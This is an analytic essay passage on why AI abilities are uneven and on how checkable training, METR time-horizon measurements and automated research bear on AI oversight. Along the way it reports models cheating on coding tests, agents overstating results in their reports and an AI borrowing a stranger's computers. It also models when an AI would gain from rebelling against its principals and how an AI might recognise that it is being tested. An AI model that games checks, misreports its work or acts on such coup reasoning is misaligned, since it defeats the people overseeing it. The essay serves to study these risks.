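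Such tests are weaker evidence about misconduct that also requires abilities the AI still lacks. In the adapted version of McMahon and Slantchev's model, the jagged agent would gain from rebelling only if its chance of coping after a coup was above 43%. An agent with a 20% chance would stay loyal whether or not it cared about its principal. If a later version had a 60% chance, people could infer almost nothing about its conduct from the earlier version's loyalty.

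The later version may also have learned different habits. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without the early tasks on accepting failure, partly because its employees found that version more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake that probably made the model's conduct worse. So two models with almost the same abilities can behave differently because they were trained differently.

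If the booking company's agent became good enough at negotiating to lie to suppliers without being caught, its honesty with them would count as evidence from then on, but its earlier years of honest negotiation still would not.

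## Why AI is strongest at checkable work, and whether the unevenness will last

Like the booking company's imaginary agent, real models tend to be better at writing code than at planning a business. A computer can test code in seconds, but people have to judge a business plan, and that often takes years. This difference affects how developers can train models, and it explains much of the unevenness in current models' abilities.

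### How training on checkable rewards works

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its scores change how it behaves later. For programming, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes many solutions to the same problem.
2. A computer runs each solution against a set of tests and gives it 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
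3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model so that the steps in above-average solutions become more likely and the steps in below-average ones less likely.

Suppose a model can tackle a problem in two ways. A careful method passes the tests 50% of the time and a hasty one 10% of the time, but the model uses the careful method in only 10 of every 100 attempts. About 5 of those pass, along with 9 of the 90 hasty ones, so the average pass rate is 14%. The careful method beats that average by 36 percentage points and the hasty one falls short by 4, so training favours the careful one. If each round of training multiplies the odds of choosing the careful method by 1.5, after ten rounds the model will choose it about 87% of the time, and its overall pass rate will rise to about 45%.

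Nobody had to explain the careful method to the model, or even know that the method existed. Because a model that learns from tests can keep any method that works, it can surpass people more easily than a model that only imitates them.

But the tests have to be reliable. Suppose a human judge replaces them and approves good work 55% of the time and bad work 45% of the time. The gap between the two methods' scores shrinks from 40 percentage points to 4, and detecting it takes more than a hundred times as many attempts. A biased judge does more harm than an erratic one. If the judge approves persuasive nonsense 70% of the time, the model will learn to write persuasive nonsense, much as the homeowner's bonus in the multitask model led to faster but less careful work.

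Slow feedback is another obstacle. A computer that takes ten seconds to run its tests can score 8,640 attempts a day, whereas a single strategy for a hotel business might take three years to score. The model also has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. In 64 attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, it has a 47% chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%. Developers therefore need problems that get harder gradually, which mathematics and programming provide.

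Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the central question as how far progress on checkable work carries over to work that is harder to measure. Some progress does carry over. In Mollick's tests, Fable 5.2 produced an impressive business plan, which no computer could have marked. But the same model's poetry course was dull, and there was no automatic test for dullness that developers could have used to train the fault away.

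### What a check tells the principal

Clients usually hire human experts for work they can't judge themselves. A patient needs an obstetrician's advice because she lacks medical knowledge, and for the same reason she can't tell whether the advice is good. Training AI on checkable rewards partly breaks this link between expertise and hidden information, because AI tends to be furthest ahead of people in work where somebody can test the result.

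The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. It is the claim that wherever the function equals zero, apart from the points −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is exactly one half. Anyone who knows Lean can write that statement in a few lines. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long, and Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checked that every step followed logically from earlier ones.

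Even a valid proof can mislead if it relies on an unproved assumption or proves something weaker than it seems to. Lean's community had ruled out the second problem here. An example of that problem involves Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could instantly prove this for even numbers below 100, and Lean would accept the proof, but the conjecture would remain open. People can catch this kind of gap by carefully reading the short statement being proved, which is much easier than reading 17 million lines.

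Once people have made those checks, they can accept the theorem without knowing the AI's motives, because even an AI that wanted to deceive them would have needed a correct proof to pass. Few people who delegate work to a human expert have ever had such a strong guarantee.

The guarantee is also narrow, because Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is economical or insightful. On 25 November a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines appeared. The earlier version was more than 200 times as long, but Lean accepted both, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed them. Lean's acceptance doesn't help a mathematician understand why the hypothesis is true or judge whether the method will work on other problems. It also wouldn't have revealed anything else the AI had done along the way, such as borrowing a stranger's computers.

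Who can check the work, and when, also matters. A developer may be able to score a kind of work during training even though a user can't check it later.

| Work | How a developer can score it | How a user can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Run the checker | Run the checker | Whether the proof is useful or enlightening |
| Mathematics problem | Compare the result with a known answer | Often no quick way, because a new problem has no answer key | Bad reasoning that reached the right answer |
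| Software | Run tests | Run tests, if someone has written good ones | Security flaws and code that is hard to maintain |
| Break-in | See whether the agent found a planted file | The attacker can tell, but the victim may not | Whether anyone authorised it |
| Five-year strategy | Ask a judge | Wait | How much was luck |

Checkable work can still be harmful. Success at hacking is easy to score, which helps explain why AI has become so good at it, but the scoring does not protect the victim. When Claude models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises, they were looking for the kind of planted information that such scoring would reward them for finding.

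An AI can also cheat on a test. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reported that the model scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and that OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats. A check protects the principal only if faking a pass is harder than earning one. That is almost certainly true of Lean, but a few hastily written software tests offer much less protection.

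### Measuring longer and messier work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of how far these abilities extend. Its researchers ask skilled people to do a set of tasks and record how long they take. They then give AI models the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the 50% time horizon and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 10 hours and a k of 0.86, which matches the ratio that Mineault and colleagues found between 80% and 50% horizons, a model would succeed at 88% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for ten hours.

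The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, from tasks that take a person 12 hours to tasks that take three working weeks.

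These tasks strongly favour checkable work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an earlier set as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and criteria a computer could apply. A January note by a METR researcher (METR, 2026) adds that every task was self-contained, although most human projects that last for months require collaboration. None of the tasks involved going back and forth with a person. The note concludes that there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project.

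The numbers themselves are uncertain too. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but with a range from 5.3 to 66. The set contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only a guess at how long a person would need. Three later findings help to show which conclusions are safe:

- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. A consistent error in those times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.
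- ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time as well.
- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

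We know the speed of the trend with more confidence than the horizon of any one model, and steps of the same size on the chart don't always represent the same amount of progress.

METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depended on judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. That account is second-hand, and the result depends on how strict the researchers were, so the exact count matters less than the contrast with the models' coding results. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

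### Research by AI agents

AI research combines checkable and uncheckable work. An experiment produces a number, but somebody has to decide which experiment is worth running and how to interpret the number.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models, which had the advantage of already knowing of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

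A computer could measure how well each new method worked, so a lack of feedback doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Running a real experiment takes far more resources than running a software test, so a researcher can't try every idea. Someone with good judgment can guess which few are promising, but the models seem to have guessed badly.

The models' written reports also overstated their results. A manager who read only the reports would have been misled, though the measurements showed how little the models had achieved. The agency problem was now in the reporting rather than the work itself. Companies that let AI agents run experiments could avoid some of this problem by asking for the raw results and having a separate program calculate the gains.

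In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions on which the human authors had not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to establish a failure rate, but as in Owen's experiment, the agents built what the research needed and did not produce research that an expert would accept.

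OpenAI's experience is more mixed. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. Two months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported further OpenAI figures showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

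The last figure shows that AI doesn't always do well at work people can check. Engineers can usually test whether such code works and how fast it runs, but perhaps the agents lacked knowledge that OpenAI's engineers had picked up over years of working with the company's systems.

### Four reasons why unevenness might last

Toner's 2025 talk gives four reasons why unevenness might last, one of which is that some work is hard to check. Her example is arranging a summer for two or three children, which involves comparing camps, reading reviews and finding out where their friends are going. Although parents find this tiresome rather than intellectually demanding, a developer would struggle to write a reward for it.

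AI's abilities are also uneven because the context for some jobs is easier to give to an AI. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model, but a colleague of Toner's who manages finances at Georgetown University relies on several awkward websites, partly outdated documents, and a sense of whom to call for an exception. An AI built to learn all this might have to start over at another university.

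Some evidence suggests that context matters a great deal. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those that OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. In one comparison, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, while the one OpenAI measured was about 12 minutes.

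Critics of this comparison suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Extrapolating from one index to another also adds error. Still, only very large errors could explain a thirtyfold difference, and simple jobs do take people a long time when they first join a company.

Toner's third source of unevenness is opposition. A scientist using AI wants it to succeed, but a shop's AI deals with customers and hackers who may want it to fail, and an army's AI faces an enemy with every reason to trick it. High average reliability helps much less against an opponent who is looking for failures. If an AI mishandles one in a thousand possible messages, an ordinary customer will almost never see it fail, but an attacker who can try 5,000 different messages has a 99% chance of finding one that makes it fail.

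Finally, robots have improved quickly at physical work since Toner spoke, but she also argues that the boundary between mental and physical work is less clear than it looks. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment and tinkers until they work. An experienced colleague could advise him over a video call, which would count as remote mental work, but the colleague would be drawing on decades of handling such equipment. An AI that had only read about it might give worse advice.

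A year later, these four sources of unevenness look likely to last for different lengths of time. People can quickly give an AI access to documents and websites, and robots are already better at many tasks than they were last summer. Poor judgment on tasks without quick feedback seems harder to fix, since METR's researchers still found a clear gap there in late 2026. Opposition may remain a problem the longest, because attackers improve too.

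### A straight line to human level

The opposite view is that the unevenness will go away. Toner describes a chart from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, as the epitome of this view. The chart plots growing computing power and labels GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high school student. A straight line then continues up to an automated AI researcher.

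No school year matches an actual model well. Toner notes that leading models in 2024 answered about half the questions on a PhD-level science test but had trouble determining whether two lines crossed once or twice. Yet the chart's overall direction has held up better than its comparison with children. Models that are better at one thing are usually better at others. OpenAI has its research intern and is now aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

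Both sides could turn out to be right, because an AI can pass human level everywhere while remaining very uneven. Take a model that stands three standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and one below it in judgment. If its mathematics improves by one standard deviation a year and its judgment by half of one, then after four years it will stand at +7 and +1. The gap has widened from 4 to 6, but the model no longer has an ability that is below the human average. (The jaggedness index J, which ignores everything above +3, would fall from 2 to 1.)

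People who rely on an AI's weaknesses for protection should therefore care less about whether its abilities become even than about when each one passes the level that matters. Toner also calls for more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them, while accepting that AI may exceed people at most or all things in the long run.

### Whether automated research will fill the gaps

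If AI takes over AI research, it could become good at hard-to-check work soon after it masters checkable work. On this view, a model's weaknesses are research problems, so once AI can do the research, it can correct whatever it is still bad at.

In November 2026 METR published evidence that part of this process has begun. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff, and they concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

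The public can't examine much of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid revealing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for crediting AI. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

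Cotra (2026), who had not seen the unredacted report either, worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what doubling the rate of progress would require. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If methods had been providing half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must now advance three times as fast for the overall rate to double. If methods had been providing two thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast.

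Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that treats the two as equally important,

speed of discovery = √(work × computing power)

so with computing power unchanged, tripling the speed takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times. If abler models speed up the work still more, the process could feed on itself, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

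The extrapolation may fail if ideas become harder to find or experiments can't keep up. It also doesn't establish that automated research will make AI's abilities more even. The public case for acceleration rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results, so it doesn't show that judgment in particular is improving twice as fast. If research concentrates on what can be measured, faster research could even widen the gap between measurable abilities and judgment.

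To improve a model's judgment with these methods, researchers would first need a good measure of judgment. Designing one is close to the task on which METR's staff reportedly found nothing useful in the models' work. Test design is therefore an unusually important ability. While AI is bad at it, people have to supply the targets for AI's improvement. Once AI can design tests that experts trust, much work that is now uncheckable could become training material, and gaps that had looked permanent might close in months.

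Progress may not have to wait for that. Abilities that models acquire through mathematics and code might carry over to judgment, and people can design the missing tests. Owen's negative result from October also concerns publicly available models, while METR's assessment included internal ones. The two findings are consistent if AI is already a superb assistant to researchers who choose the direction of the work, though outsiders can't confirm this without the redacted evidence.

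### Which gap closes first

Several lessons about powerful people depend on something the agent lacks, and different lessons would lapse depending on what AI masters next.

| What AI masters first | The human lesson that lapses | What AI would still need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment without quick feedback | Experts need someone else to decide what is worth doing | Help with long projects and physical work |
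| Long projects | Large undertakings keep returning to people who can review them | Sensible goals and physical work |
| Physical work | Even a dictator needs soldiers and workers who might refuse | Sensible goals and help with long projects |

If AI's judgment improves first, some restraints would work better. An AI that noticed the vase in its path would be less likely to break it, and an agent that could tell when a project had gone wrong might not write an 87,500-word handbook. But the booking company's directors would have less to contribute to their own strategy and might sign whatever the agent drafted. Better judgment would also help an opportunistic AI recognise when people were testing it, so a clean record would be much weaker evidence of good values.

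If AI mastered long projects, the lesson about extending trust step by step would be weaker. A manager sees about 250 results in a working year from one-day tasks, but only one from a year-long project. The manager could ask for progress reports, but Owen's experiment suggests that those can be misleading. People now have to step in often because AI fails. An agent that could finish 95% of freelance jobs would finish three in a row 86% of the time, compared with about 7% now, so people would have much less reason to look at the work along the way.

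Robots that could do most physical work would remove the need for people who might refuse an order or report it. The robots wouldn't have to be clever. One that maintains a power station on an AI's instructions could replace a worker who would have asked what the instructions were for.

The adapted version of McMahon and Slantchev's model shows how these changes might combine. In that version, rebellion was worthwhile for the agent only if its chance of coping afterwards was above 43%. If coping requires all three abilities, and an AI's chances of managing them are 70% for judgment, 60% for long projects and 20% for physical work, its overall chance is the product of the three, about 8%, which is well below that threshold.

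| Ability raised to 95% | Chance of coping |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Judgment | 11% |
| Long projects | 13% |
| Physical work | 40% |
| Long projects and physical work | 63% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why progress in the weakest ability matters most for this restraint. Improving either of the two stronger abilities barely changes the result, while improving physical skill alone brings the AI close to the threshold. A small gain in any other ability would then take it past that threshold.

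People would probably notice progress in physical work and long projects. Anyone can watch a robot load a dishwasher, and a company will know if an agent has kept a project going for six months. But the lack of quick feedback that makes judgment hard to train also makes it hard to tell when an AI has acquired it. A company's directors might keep overruling an agent whose strategies had become better than theirs, or they might put it in charge years too early because it had learned to write strategies that sounded right.
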